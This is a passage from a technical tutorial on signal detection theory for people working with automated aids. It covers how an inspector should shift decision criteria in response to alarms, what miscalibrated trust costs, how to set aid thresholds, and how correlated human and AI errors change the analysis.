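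| −2 | 99.4% | 93.3% | −0.06 | +2.38 | 2.44 |
| −1 | 93.3% | 69.1% | −0.30 | +1.53 | 1.83 |
| 0 | 69.1% | 30.9% | −0.81 | +0.81 | 1.61 |
| +1 | 30.9% | 6.7% | −1.53 | +0.30 | 1.83 |
| +2 | 6.7% | 0.6% | −2.38 | +0.06 | 2.44 |

In Meyer and Kuchar's example, with a cutoff of −0.3, silence moved the criterion somewhat further than an alarm did. The difference is much larger at a cutoff of −1, where an alarm moves ln β by only −0.30 and silence moves it by +1.53. An inspector who moved the criterion equally far in both directions would respond too strongly to alarms and too weakly to silence, even if the total shift were correct.

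The total also changes, although the aid's ability to distinguish the parts does not. It is smallest when the cutoff is at the midpoint and grows towards both extremes. Glas and colleagues show that this is a property of the normal curve: the odds ratio is fairly constant over a wide range of thresholds and then rises steeply. It would be the same at every threshold if the readings followed logistic distributions with equal spread. (These are also bell-shaped, but with heavier tails.)

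A larger best shift therefore doesn't always mean a more useful aid. At a cutoff of −2, a dark lamp is strong evidence that a part is intact, but the lamp is dark for fewer than 7% of intact parts. It is lit for the rest, and a lit lamp is almost no evidence either way.

Aids with very different hit and false-alarm rates can also have the same total shift. Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, calculate that a marker with an odds ratio of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 10% detects only 25% of cases. Its best total shift in ln β is ln 3 = 1.10, of which the positive result accounts for 0.92 and the negative result for 0.18. An aid that is right on 63% of signals and 63% of noise cases has the same odds ratio, but its positive and negative results each move ln β by 0.55. Instructions for an aid should therefore give users both effects, or the hit and false-alarm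 rates that determine them.

Aids can also abstain. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, had people search arrays of cell-like shapes for one more distorted than the others, with help from an automated aid. All the aids had d' = 2. One gave a definite answer on every trial and was 84% reliable. The other three responded "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and their definite answers were 90%, 94% and 96% reliable. Aids with more reliable definite answers gave fewer of them.

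If "yes" and "no" are equally reliable, the best shift between them grows from 3.3 for the aid that always answered to 4.4, 5.5 and 6.4 for the others. In the simplest design, the two thresholds lie equally far from the midpoint, so an "uncertain" reading is equally probable under signal and noise, and the observer who gets one should use the unaided criterion. An aid with d' = 2 would have to abstain on about half of all trials to reach 96% reliability.

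### When the observer does not know how valid the cue is

An inspector might know only that a new lamp is equally likely to come from either of two batches. Lamps from the first batch are always correct, and lamps from the second light at random for half of all parts. The best shift is infinite for a lamp from the first batch and zero for a lamp from the second. The average of these two shifts is infinite, so an inspector who used it would always follow a lamp that may be worthless.

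The inspector should instead average the hit rates and false-alarm rates. The hit rate is 100% for a perfect lamp and 50% for a random one, for an average of 75%. The false-alarm rates are 0% and 50%, for an average of 25%. For a single decision, the inspector should therefore treat the lamp as 75% accurate and shift ln β by 2.20.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Suppose inspectors test 200 parts with perfect lamps and 200 with random ones, and half the parts in each group are faulty. The perfect lamps light for 100 faulty parts and no intact ones, and the random lamps light for 50 of each. Of the 200 lit lamps, 150 are for faulty parts. For an inspector who doesn't know which kind of lamp they have, the odds of a fault when the lamp lights are therefore 3 to 1, the same as with an aid known to be 75% accurate.

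The principle is older than the problem of automated cues. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, considers a dishonest gambler's coin, which may be fair or loaded towards either side, with no reason to suspect one side more than the other. Someone betting on the next toss should treat the coin as fair, because only the average probability of heads matters for that toss. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues for using the average because, if someone's betting odds differed from it, a clever opponent could offer them unfavourable bets that they would have to accept.

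Averaging the shifts also gives the wrong answer in less extreme cases. If an aid is equally likely to be 60% or 90% accurate, the inspector should treat it as 75% accurate, with a shift of 2.20. The average of the two best shifts is 2.60. The curve steepens above 50%, so when the possible accuracies all lie above that point, an inspector who is unsure which is correct should always shift by less than the average of the best shifts.

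Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare two models of how someone should respond to a source they do not know. In one, by Bovens and Hartmann, a source is either perfectly reliable or answers at random, as in the example of the two batches. The best shift also depends on how often a random source says "yes", a separate parameter usually set at one half. If the worthless lamps lit for only 10% of parts, the averaged hit rate would be 55% and the averaged false-alarm rate 5%. An alarm would then lower ln β by 2.40 and silence would raise it by 0.75, for a total shift of 3.15.

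Olsson's model allows every degree of reliability, from always right to always wrong. Only the average reliability affects how far a report should change a belief. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the average is 50% and the first cue should not shift the criterion. An observer therefore needs some reason to think an aid is more likely to be right than wrong before responding to it.

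The 75% rule holds for one decision because the inspector learns nothing between cues. Over several decisions with feedback, each outcome changes the probability that the lamp is perfect. In the example with two batches, one error proves that the lamp is random, and the best shift drops to zero. One correct output raises the probability of a perfect lamp from 1/2 to 2/3, so the inspector should treat the lamp as 83% accurate and shift by 3.2. After five correct outputs in a row, the probability is 32/33 and the best shift is 8.3.

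Repeated readings of the same part also need separate treatment when the lamp's batch is unknown. Two alarms from an aid known to be 75% accurate, with independent errors, would multiply the odds of a fault by 3 × 3 = 9. Two alarms from a lamp of unknown batch multiply the odds by only 5. A faulty part lights the lamp twice with probability 1 if the lamp is perfect and 1/4 if it is random, an average of 5/8. For an intact part, the probabilities are 0 and 1/4, an average of 1/8. If the lamp lights once and stays dark once, it must be random, and the inspector should return to the unaided criterion.

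## What does the right shift gain, and what does a wrong one cost?

An inspector who uses the right two criteria makes fewer errors than one who ignores the lamp. The size of the reduction depends on the sensitivities of both the inspector and the aid. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible aided sensitivity for many pairs of observer and aid sensitivities. For each pair, they tried a range of cutoffs for the aid, recalculated the observer's two best criteria each time, and kept the combination with the highest aided sensitivity.

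When observer and aid both have d' = 1, the best aided sensitivity is about 1.3. If half of all parts are faulty, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the aid raises the share of correct decisions from 69.1% to 74.2%, or 51 more per thousand parts. An aid with d'A = 0.5 raises the same observer's sensitivity to only 1.08 and accuracy to 70.5%. With an aid of d'A = 2, the pair reaches a sensitivity of 2.06 and an accuracy of 84.8%, but the aid alone would reach 84.1%.

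### What a yes-or-no cue leaves out

The inspector could do better if the aid displayed its reading instead of lighting a lamp. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, explains how to combine two independent, normally distributed sources of evidence. The observer multiplies each source by a weight and adds the results. The averages then add in proportion to the weights, and the variances add in proportion to the squared weights. With weights wH and wA, the combined sensitivity is therefore:

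d' = (wH × d'H + wA × d'A) / √(wH² + wA²)

It is highest when each weight is proportional to the sensitivity of its source, which gives √(d'H² + d'A²). This is the ceiling for an aid that passes on its full evidence. Meyer and Kuchar assumed that a yes-or-no aid would follow a similar formula with something subtracted for the lost information. The version that best fitted their computed values was:

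aided d' ≈ √(d'H² + d'A² − 0.3 × d'H × d'A)

| Observer's d' | Aid's d' | Best with a yes-or-no cue | Approximation | Ceiling with the full reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.06 | 2.10 | 2.24 |

The approximation accounts for 99.7% of the variance in the computed values. According to the technical note *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, it assumes that the aid's own cutoff is the best one for the pair. It also fails for very weak aids. When d'A is less than 0.3 times d'H, the formula gives a value below d'H, which would mean that the aid necessarily hurts performance. The true optimum is never below d'H, because the observer can ignore the cue.

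The lamp loses information because it treats all readings on the same side of its threshold alike. Suppose an aid has d'A = 1 and a threshold at the midpoint. A reading 0.1 above the threshold is only 1.1 times as probable for a faulty part as for an intact one, while a reading 2 above it is 7.4 times as probable. Both light the lamp, and the inspector knows only that a lit lamp is 2.24 times as probable for a faulty part. The inspector therefore gives too much weight to the weak reading and too little to the strong one. With the full readings, the inspector and aid together would get 76.0% of parts right, so the lamp provides about three quarters of the possible gain.

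With a strong aid, the lamp provides a much smaller share. An inspector with d'H = 1 would get 86.8% right if they saw the readings of an aid with d'A = 2, compared with 84.8% if they saw only the lamp. From the readings, the inspector could tell which of the aid's outputs were close calls and overrule those on modest evidence. With only the lamp, they need evidence stronger than 5.3 to 1 to overrule any output, close call or not.

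The gain over the better partner alone is largest when the inspector and the aid are equally good, because each can then correct many of the other's errors. In a thousand parts, an aid with d'A = 1 makes 309 errors. An equally sensitive inspector who uses the best cutoffs corrects 117 of them and wrongly overrides 66 correct outputs. An aid with d'A = 2 makes only 159 errors, and the same inspector corrects 19 of them and wrongly overrides 13 correct outputs. An aid with d'A = 0.5 changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so it can change the inspector's decision only when their own evidence is almost evenly balanced. In those cases, the better decision is only slightly more likely to be correct.

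All these gains are calculated assuming that the observer and the aid err independently. Meyer and Kuchar expect gains to be smaller in practice, because the observer and the aid often receive correlated information.

### How much a wrong shift costs

When the observer and the aid both have d' = 1, the aid is 69% accurate and the best shift in ln β is 1.61. That shift raises the observer's accuracy from 69.1% to 74.2%. Shifting by half that amount gives 73.1%, which is more than three quarters of the gain, and shifting by twice that amount gives 72.0%, which is more than half of it.

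The losses are small because a moderately wrong shift changes only borderline decisions. Suppose the lamp is lit and the inspector's own evidence is −0.6. The best cutoff with a lit lamp is −0.81, so the inspector should discard the part. If the inspector shifts only half as far, the cutoff is −0.40 and the part passes. The part has a 55% chance of being faulty, so passing it instead of discarding it raises the chance of an error only from 45% to 55%. Losses this small may be one reason people settle for small shifts.

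A stronger pair of observer and aid has more to gain. An observer with d'H = 2 gets 84.1% right without an aid and 94.7% with the best shift for an aid that is 93% accurate. Half the best shift gives 92.8%, and twice the best shift gives 93.4%. Half the shift is better than having no aid but slightly worse than letting the aid decide alone. This observer has to make at least 52% of the best shift to improve on the aid. People may well fall short of that. In *Leaving money on the table*, an experiment with 127 participants, aided performance was furthest from the optimum when the aid was most reliable.

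Meyer and Kuchar describe such errors with a single number, the actual shift divided by the best shift. The observer trusts the aid too little if this ratio is below 1 and too much if it is above 1. The ratio is the same whether one measures the shift in ln β or in cutoffs, because the observer's sensitivity cancels. At a ratio of 0, the observer works as if alone. As the ratio grows very large, the observer just obeys the aid, and the pair performs like the aid alone. Accuracy rises from the observer's own level at 0 to its peak at 1, then falls towards the aid's level.

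The next table applies this to an observer with d'H = 1, who is right 69.1% of the time without the cue. Signals and noise are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally bad.

| Aid's d' | Aid alone | Half the best shift | Best shift | Twice the best shift | Ratios at which the pair beats both partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 70.2% | 70.5% | 69.4% | 0 to 2.1 |
| 1 | 69.1% | 73.1% | 74.2% | 72.0% | any above 0 |
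| 2 | 84.1% | 82.3% | 84.8% | 84.2% | above 0.70 |
| 3 | 93.3% | 91.5% | 93.3% | 93.3% | above 0.87 |

When the observer and the aid are equally sensitive, they do at least as well together as either does alone, as long as the observer shifts in the right direction. An observer who trusts a weaker aid too much, shifting more than about twice the best amount, would do better alone. With a stronger aid, the danger is trusting it too little. An observer who makes half the best shift with the d'A = 2 aid scores 1.8 percentage points below the aid alone, while the best shift would score only 0.7 points above it. At d'A = 3, the best shift gains about three decisions in 10,000 over the aid alone, and the observer must make 87% of that shift to gain anything.

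Meyer and Kuchar conclude that designers should think carefully before pairing a person and an aid with very different sensitivities. But they note that a weak aid may still save effort if its output is easier to get than other information, and that experienced operators may use alerts to keep track of the wider situation.

The ratio measures the distance between the two criteria but not where they lie. If the inspector with the 69% aid keeps the ideal distance but places both criteria 0.5 too high, the ratio is still exactly 1, but accuracy drops from 74.2% to 72.8%. Aided sensitivity also barely changes, at 1.30, because it is designed to ignore a general bias towards "yes" or "no". Assessing such an inspector therefore also requires comparing each criterion with its best value.

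Aided sensitivity also can't show whether a wrong shift is too small or too large. With the 69% aid, an inspector who makes half the best shift and one who makes 1.65 times the best shift both get 73.1% right, though the first should trust the lamp more and the second should trust it less. Jones gives a similar warning about research on combined senses, where different ways of combining evidence often predict nearly the same sensitivity. To tell the two inspectors apart, a researcher has to calculate the hit and false-alarm rates separately for lit and dark lamps.

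The ratio is undefined for a worthless cue because the best shift is zero, but shifting still lowers accuracy. An observer with d'H = 1 who treats a random lamp as 69% accurate drops from 69.1% to 64.2%, about the same loss as from ignoring a lamp that really is 69% accurate. An observer with d'H = 2 who treats a random lamp as 93% accurate drops from 84.1% to 68.7%, a loss of 15 points, compared with 11 points from ignoring a lamp that really is 93% accurate.

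### Setting the aid's threshold and the observer's together

The inspector's best criteria depend on the aid's threshold, and the best threshold for the aid depends on what the inspector will do when the lamp lights. According to Sorkin and Woods, designers usually choose the threshold that gives the aid itself the best hit and false-alarm rates. In their analysis, this setting is not the best one for human and machine together.

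Papastavrou and Athans, in *On Optimal Distributed Decision Architectures In A Hypothesis Testing Environment*, treat the general problem of two detectors in series. A "consulting" detector sends a yes-or-no message to a "primary" one, which combines it with evidence of its own and makes the final decision. Three thresholds describe the pair, one for the aid and two for the observer. The observer's two follow the familiar rule. The aid's criterion has to satisfy a third equation:

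β(aid) = [(1 − p)/p] × U × [false-alarm rate(present) − false-alarm rate(absent)] / [hit rate(present) − hit rate(absent)]

The rates are again the observer's. The lamp affects the outcome only when it changes the observer's decision. The upper difference is how often it changes the decision on an intact part, causing a false alarm, and the lower difference is how often it changes the decision on a faulty part, preventing a miss. If the observer always obeys the lamp, both differences are 1, and the aid should use the same criterion as a detector working alone. If the observer always ignores the lamp, both are zero, and the aid's criterion doesn't affect the outcome.

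In Meyer and Kuchar's example, where a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, the lamp changes the decision for 59% of intact parts and 39% of faulty ones. The equation gives β(aid) = 0.5 × 0.59/0.39, or about 0.75, which corresponds to a cutoff of −0.29. Moving the aid's cutoff from −0.3 to −0.29 slightly changes the inspector's best cutoffs, which in turn slightly change the aid's, until it settles at about −0.28. The original cutoff of −0.3 was therefore almost ideal for the pair. The aid's best cutoff on its own would be −0.69. If an engineer chose that value and the inspector adjusted to it perfectly, errors would cost 34.9 units per hundred parts instead of 34.5. Without an aid, they would cost about 40.

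The choice matters more when signals are rare. Suppose 10% of parts are faulty, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the observer and the aid each have d' = 2. Working alone, either one should use a cutoff of 1.10 and would make 70 errors per thousand parts.

| Per thousand parts | Aid's cutoff best for the aid alone | Aid's cutoff best for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's cutoff | 1.10 | 0.45 |
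| Faulty parts that light the lamp | 46 of 100 | 71 of 100 |
| Intact parts that light the lamp | 16 of 900 | 67 of 900 |
| Observer's best cutoff, lamp lit | −0.52 | −0.03 |
| Observer's best cutoff, lamp dark | 1.40 | 1.68 |
| Errors by the pair | 51 | 47 |

The lenient setting, which is better for the inspector and the lamp together, lights the lamp more than twice as often as the strict one, and nearly half of its alarms are false. The inspector can reject most of these false alarms, but will discard a faulty item that the lamp missed only if it looks very suspicious. A designer who judged the aid by its own errors would prefer the strict setting, because the aid alone makes 70 errors per thousand at that setting and 96 at the lenient one.

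If a technician lowers the aid's cutoff from 1.10 to 0.45, the inspector must adjust too. An inspector who knows about the change and adjusts makes four fewer errors per thousand. If the inspector keeps the old pair of cutoffs, errors rise from 50.7 to 51.5 per thousand, because the inspector is treating a lit lamp as stronger evidence than it now is.

In both examples, the aid's best threshold is closer to neutral when it is paired with the observer than when it works alone, because the observer already allows for the base rate and the consequences of errors. Pairing therefore makes the best threshold stricter when misses are serious and more lenient when signals are rare.

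### A test with drivers

*An experimental comparison of conservative versus optimal collision avoidance warning system thresholds* (Lehto, Papastavrou and colleagues, 2000) tested the idea in a driving simulator. Drivers earned money for safe decisions about overtaking, and a system warned them when the probability that the gap was too small exceeded a threshold. At one setting, the system never warned. At a second, which would have been best for the warning system alone, it missed no dangerous gaps but gave frequent false alarms. At the third, which was best for driver and system together according to the model, it missed some dangerous gaps but gave no false alarms.

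As the model predicted, drivers did best with the third setting, and the second was better than no warnings. With the second setting, four of the ten drivers sometimes ignored a warning and tried a risky pass, possibly because of earlier false alarms. The result supports designing for the driver and warning system together, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from drivers weighing warnings as the model assumes. A warning that is never false is also much easier to use, because a driver only has to obey it.

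Meyer and Kuchar report that in an earlier experiment (Papastavrou and Lehto, 1995), a human and an alert together did better than either alone, and that people's sensitivity may have differed depending on whether an alert was present. One explanation is that an alert makes people examine the evidence more carefully. If so, d'H would take two values in the three equations, one for each output of the aid.

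The same line of work covers permanent warnings, such as product labels. These are cues with H = F = 1, so they justify no shift. Lehto and Papastavrou (1991), in *A Distributed Signal Detection Theory Model*, compared permanent warnings with selective ones and concluded that selectivity always makes a warning more effective. This has to be true for an ideal observer, because a selective warning can only add information. But an observer who overreacts to a weak selective warning can still do worse because of it, like the inspector who believes a random lamp.

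Some devices let users set the threshold. In the quality control task of Botzer and colleagues, 72 engineering students set it themselves, knowing the fault rate and the payoffs. Because they decided from the cue alone, the threshold only had to suit the aid. Their settings were still not optimal, but came closest when the students also saw the predictive values for each setting. Botzer and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998), in which about 30% of users' adjustments went in the wrong direction. Those users still performed almost as well as people whose system set the best threshold automatically. A flat peak, like the one in Meyer and Kuchar's example, would produce that pattern.

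### Which detector should decide last?

An inspector could also judge each part without seeing the lamp, and a fixed rule could then combine the two verdicts. Papastavrou and Athans prove that this parallel arrangement is never better than a series one, in which the observer sees the cue first. An observer who sees the cue can still judge the part without using it, combine the two verdicts by the fixed rule, and reach the same decision as the parallel pair. They also have options that the parallel pair lacks, such as overruling the lamp only on strong evidence. With d' = 1 for both inspector and lamp, equal thresholds, and a rule that discards a part only if both verdicts are "faulty", the parallel pair gets at most 72.9% right, compared with 74.2% in series.

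The order of the two detectors also matters. When the aid has d' = 2 and the observer has d' = 1, the best aided sensitivity is 2.06. If they swap sensitivities, so that the better detector decides last, it is 2.16, and accuracy rises from 84.8% to 86.0%. The final detector uses its evidence in full, while the first one has to reduce its evidence to a yes or a no, so it is better to lose detail from the weaker source. (Meyer and Kuchar's approximation gives 2.10 in both cases, because it treats the two sensitivities alike.)

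Papastavrou and Athans found numerically that the better detector should always decide last when the evidence is normal with equal spread, but they could not prove it. This is not always true for other kinds of evidence, as they showed by constructing two detectors, one better than the other, whose evidence takes only a few distinct values. When the unaided criterion is 1, the pair errs in 20% of cases if the better detector goes first and 21% if it goes last. When the criterion is 0.4, the better detector should go last, because the pair then errs in 17.9% of cases instead of 18.3%.

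If the weaker detector in that example can send three messages instead of two, the better detector should decide last at both criteria. The weaker detector can then pass on everything it observes, because its evidence has only three possible values.

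## When does the simple rule need correcting?

The simple rule is valid only if the observer and the aid err independently. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. One person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of ill people and 1% of healthy ones. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise it to 83.1%. But if the doctor and the system always flag the same people, perhaps because both rely on the same X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5% after the second flag.

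### Shared errors

Most pairs of observer and aid fall between these extremes. An oil smear might look like a crack to both the inspector and the sensor, while a scratch might fool only one of them. Let ρ be the correlation between the inspector's evidence, x, and the aid's reading among parts in the same state, faulty or intact.

Suppose that both kinds of evidence follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and that zero is the midpoint on each scale. An inspector who has seen x can predict part of the aid's reading. Among faulty parts that look like x, the average reading is d'A/2 + ρ(x − d'H/2). Among intact parts that look like x, it is −d'A/2 + ρ(x + d'H/2). The difference between these averages is d'A − ρd'H, and the readings in each group have a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²). The aid's sensitivity among parts that look alike to the inspector is therefore:

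remaining d'A = (d'A − ρ × d'H) / √(1 − ρ²)

When d'A = ρ × d'H, the cue adds nothing to the observer's own evidence, so the best shift is zero whatever the base rate and the costs.

For example, when d'A = 1, d'H = 2, ρ = 0.5 and the aid's threshold is at its midpoint, the lamp lights for 69% of faulty parts and 31% of intact ones, so it is a valid cue for someone who can't see the parts. But among parts with x = 1, it lights for 72% of both faulty and intact parts. Among parts with x = −1, it lights for 28% of both. The aid's reading is equivalent to half the inspector's evidence plus noise unrelated to faults.

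Amin and colleagues describe the same situation as a human and an AI each averaging some clues from a common pool. Their overlap coefficient is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. In the notation used here, it equals ρ × d'H/d'A, which is 1 in the example. An aid that averaged a quarter of the inspector's clues, and no others, would have exactly the example's values.

When the remaining sensitivity is not zero, the rule for β still holds, but H and F must be the aid's rates among parts whose appearance falls exactly at the inspector's cutoff. The cutoff then appears on both sides of the equation, so one has to solve it numerically. The shift now also depends on the base rate and the costs, because they affect where the cutoff lies. The next table gives results for d'A = 1 and d'H = 2, with half of all parts faulty and equal costs. Without the aid, the inspector is right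 84.1% of the time.

| Correlation (ρ) | Remaining d'A | Best shift (Δ ln β) | Accuracy with the best shift | Accuracy with the simple rule's shift of 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 84.7% | 84.3% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| 0.8 | −1.00 | −1.16 | 85.6% | 79.1% |

At ρ = 0.8, the best shift reverses, and a lit lamp should make the inspector require stronger evidence before calling a part faulty. The aid is weak at detecting faults but responds strongly to whatever misleads the inspector. If a part looks suspicious and the lamp is lit, a smear that affected both the inspector and the aid is a more likely explanation than a fault.

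The last column shows the results for an inspector who ignores the correlation. Amin and colleagues analyze this mistake, called correlation neglect, for a person who estimates a quantity after seeing the AI's own estimate. Even a weak AI helps if the person already has less than half of its clues, but it makes their estimates worse if they have more than half, because they count the shared clues twice. In the row for ρ = 0.25, the overlap is exactly one half, and the inspector who ignores the correlation gains almost nothing.

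Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested how shared information affects people working with an automated alarm. Participants used the alarm to help them monitor a system for abnormal states while also doing an easy or difficult tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored sets of information that were independent, partially independent or dependent. The pair's combined sensitivity fell as the sets became more dependent. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially in the more dependent conditions, which Elvers and Elrif thought were probably more typical of real life.

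Correlations also vary widely between tasks. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Human and model errors correlated at 0.96 on questions about future events and at 0.22 on the results of 43 social science experiments. These correlations are across all questions, not within signal and noise, so they can't be used directly as ρ. A prompt that asked for contrarian reasoning lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, respectively. On the social science experiments, this prompt made the model's own forecasts less accurate but the combined human and model forecasts slightly more accurate.

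A manufacturer could estimate ρ by asking inspectors to rate parts without the lamp and correlating their ratings with the aid's readings, separately for faulty and intact parts. Pooling all parts would exaggerate the correlation, because faulty parts tend to score higher on both scales. With sensitivities of 1 and 2 and half of all parts faulty, the pooled correlation is 0.32 even when the errors are independent. Jones also warns against inferring ρ from disappointing joint performance, since weighting the two sources badly produces the same shortfall.

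### Cues that change the evidence

Meyer and Kuchar assume that an alert leaves the distributions of the observer's evidence unchanged. But an inspector might examine a part more closely when the lamp is lit. Suppose this raises d'H from 1 to 2 for those parts, while the aid has d'A = 1 and a neutral threshold. The best ln β with the lamp lit is still −0.81, but the higher d'H moves the cutoff from −0.81 to −0.40. With this cutoff, the closer examination raises overall accuracy from 74.2% to 80.1%. A researcher who measured only the cutoff and assumed a constant d'H would conclude that the inspector responds too weakly to the lamp.

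A cue could also make the evidence itself look more like a signal. This is hard to distinguish from a change of criterion, because adding 0.4 to all of an observer's evidence produces the same answers as lowering the criterion by 0.4. Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, separated the two by varying when the cue appeared, since a cue that comes after the stimulus has gone can affect only the decision.

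Thirty people watched 30 striped patches flash by in half a second and judged whether the average tilt was left or right. A cue predicted the answer correctly two thirds of the time. In some blocks it came before the patches, and in others it came half a second after the last one. Each patch appeared in the same place as the one before it and erased its trace, so a late cue had no lingering image to act on.

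Early cues had a smaller effect than late ones, whereas one might expect a larger effect if they altered perception as well as the decision. The cutoffs for left and right cues were 0.46 apart with early cues and 0.82 apart with late ones, compared with an ideal of 1.13. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two timings, and neither did the weight that people gave to each moment of the display or to each angle of tilt. People who shifted more with early cues also shifted more with late ones (r = 0.75; measurement error limited the highest possible value to about 0.82).

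The results favor a change of criterion alone, at least for this kind of cue. The cue indicated which answer was likely, but it could not help people decide where to look because the patches always appeared at the center of the screen.

### Cues that mark a location

A cue that marks a location can raise sensitivity even if it doesn't make anything easier to see. Suppose an inspector has to decide whether a part has a crack in any of several places. A simple strategy is to compare the most suspicious place with a threshold. The more places there are, the more likely an intact one is to look cracked by chance.

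If d' is 2 at each place and half of all parts are cracked, an inspector using the best threshold for each case is right 84% of the time with one possible place, 75% with four and 67% with 16. A reliable mark that narrows 16 places to four therefore raises accuracy from 67% to 75% by excluding 12 sources of false alarms. An ordinary lamp, which lights for the part as a whole, doesn't rule out any of the 16. Meyer and Kuchar report that in Murrell's search experiment, people benefited only from cues that marked a location. A mark may also improve d' at a place by drawing attention to it, and a higher hit rate at marked places isn't enough to tell whether this happened or the inspector made better use of the same evidence.

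An imperfect mark calls for a different rule. If a part can have at most one crack, the odds of a crack are:

odds = [p1 × L1 + p2 × L2 + ...] / (1 − p)

Here p1 is the probability, given the mark, that the first place has a crack, L1 is the likelihood ratio of what the inspector sees there, and p is the sum of all these probabilities. The inspector should discard the part if the odds exceed the cost ratio U. Suppose a part has four possible places for a crack, and a crack is at the marked place 70% of the time and equally often at each of the other three. The likelihood ratio at the marked place should count seven times as much as the ratio at any other place. In effect, the inspector uses a lenient criterion at the mark and a strict one elsewhere.

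### Cues with more than two levels

Some aids distinguish a possible fault from a probable one. The observer then needs one criterion for each level of the cue, and the rule for each has the same form as before:

β(level) = [(1 − p)/p] × U × P(level given noise) / P(level given signal)

Suppose that an aid with d'A = 1 has thresholds at −1, 0 and +1, which divide its readings into four levels.

| Aid's output | Share of faulty parts | Share of intact parts | Effect on ln β |
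|---|---|---|---|
| Probable fault | 31% | 7% | −1.53 |
| Possible fault | 38% | 24% | −0.46 |
| Possibly intact | 24% | 38% | +0.46 |
| Probably intact | 7% | 31% | +1.53 |

With a single threshold at zero, the same aid would move ln β by 0.81 in either direction. An inspector with d'H = 1 is right 74.2% of the time with two levels, 75.5% with four and 76.0% with the full reading. Four levels therefore recover about 70% of the accuracy lost by reducing the full reading to two levels. The correct shift for a label such as "probable fault" depends on how often the aid gives that label to faulty parts and to intact ones.

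As the number of levels grows, the criterion becomes a continuous function of the aid's reading, y. With independent errors, each step of one standard deviation in y lowers ln β by d'A. The inspector should then discard the part whenever:

d'H × x + d'A × y > ln β(unaided)

This is the weighted sum of evidence that determines the maximum aided sensitivity. In Jones's version for correlated sources, the weight on the aid's reading is proportional to d'A − ρ × d'H. This weight is zero in the example where the lamp adds nothing, so showing the inspector the full reading wouldn't help either.

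An observer who doesn't know the right weights might give both sources the same weight. Bartlett and McCarley include this strategy among their benchmarks. If the sources are independent, their combined sensitivity is (d'H + d'A)/√2. The strategy works well if the two sensitivities are similar, but if one is more than about 2.4 times the other, the pair does worse than the better source alone. For example, an inspector with d'H = 1 and an aid with d'A = 3 would reach a combined sensitivity of 2.83, which is lower than the aid's own.

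### Unequal variances

Jones points out that the assumption of equal variances depends on noise not growing with signal strength. The variances can also differ because signals vary from one case to the next. For example, faulty parts range from slightly cracked to almost broken, while intact parts may all look much alike.

Suppose the evidence from intact parts has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from faulty parts has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. At β = 1, the inspector should discard parts with evidence above 0.90 or below −2.50. Each criterion has two cutoffs because extreme values in either direction are more likely under the wider distribution.

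The likelihood ratio also has a minimum of 0.45: however good a part looks, its appearance is at least 0.45 times as probable if the part is faulty as if it is intact. If half of all parts are faulty and the costs are equal, a lit lamp from a 75% accurate aid lowers β to one third. This is below the minimum, so the inspector should discard every part that lights the lamp. If the variances were equal, a good enough appearance could always outweigh an imperfect lamp.

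When the lamp is dark, β is 3 and the cutoffs are 1.82 and −3.42. The lower one hardly matters, because only about one faulty part in 600 falls below it. A single cutoff is therefore often good enough, but dividing ln β by d'H no longer gives its position.

Unequal variances can also mislead anyone who measures sensitivity. With the distributions above, an inspector who uses a single cutoff, at 0 when the lamp is lit and at 1.8 when it is dark, would have a calculated d' of 0.67 in the first case and 1.27 in the second. A researcher might conclude that the inspector looks more carefully when the lamp is dark, although the evidence has not changed. Jones recommends measuring performance at several criteria and using an index that allows for the difference in variance.

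### Payoffs that depend on the cue

If the costs of errors depend on the cue, U takes one value when the cue is present and another when it is absent. The best shift then has a second term:

Δ ln β = ln{H(1 − F)/[F(1 − H)]} + ln[U(absent)/U(present)]

The second term is positive if a miss does more harm after an alarm than without one, as in the UBS case, but it can also be negative. If a second inspector rechecks every part that set off the alarm, a miss by the first inspector does less harm after an alarm than without one, so the best shift is smaller.

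Meyer and Kuchar's first assumption is that the operator and the organization have the same payoffs, but blame often falls on the operator alone. Suppose that misses and false alarms are equally bad for a factory, but the inspector's own penalty for a miss is five times as high if the aid's lamp was lit. The inspector and the aid each have d' = 1, and half of all parts are faulty. With the lamp lit, the best ln β is −2.42 for the inspector and −0.81 for the factory. An inspector who follows their own incentives discards 97% of the intact parts that light the lamp, compared with 62% at the factory's best criterion, and overall accuracy falls from 74.2% to 72.1%.

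This inspector's shift is twice the factory's ideal, even though they may have judged the lamp's validity perfectly. The large shift could be mistaken for too much trust in the lamp. Training the inspector to trust it less would not remove the reason for the large shift, but changing the penalty would.

### Aids whose validity drifts

Sensors wear out and companies replace the models behind AI systems, so older records of an aid's performance become less relevant. An observer can count only recent cases, but a short record gives an imprecise estimate of the aid's accuracy. For an aid that is really 75% accurate, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 6 percentage points after 50 cases and 3 points after 200. The right record length depends on how quickly the aid changes.

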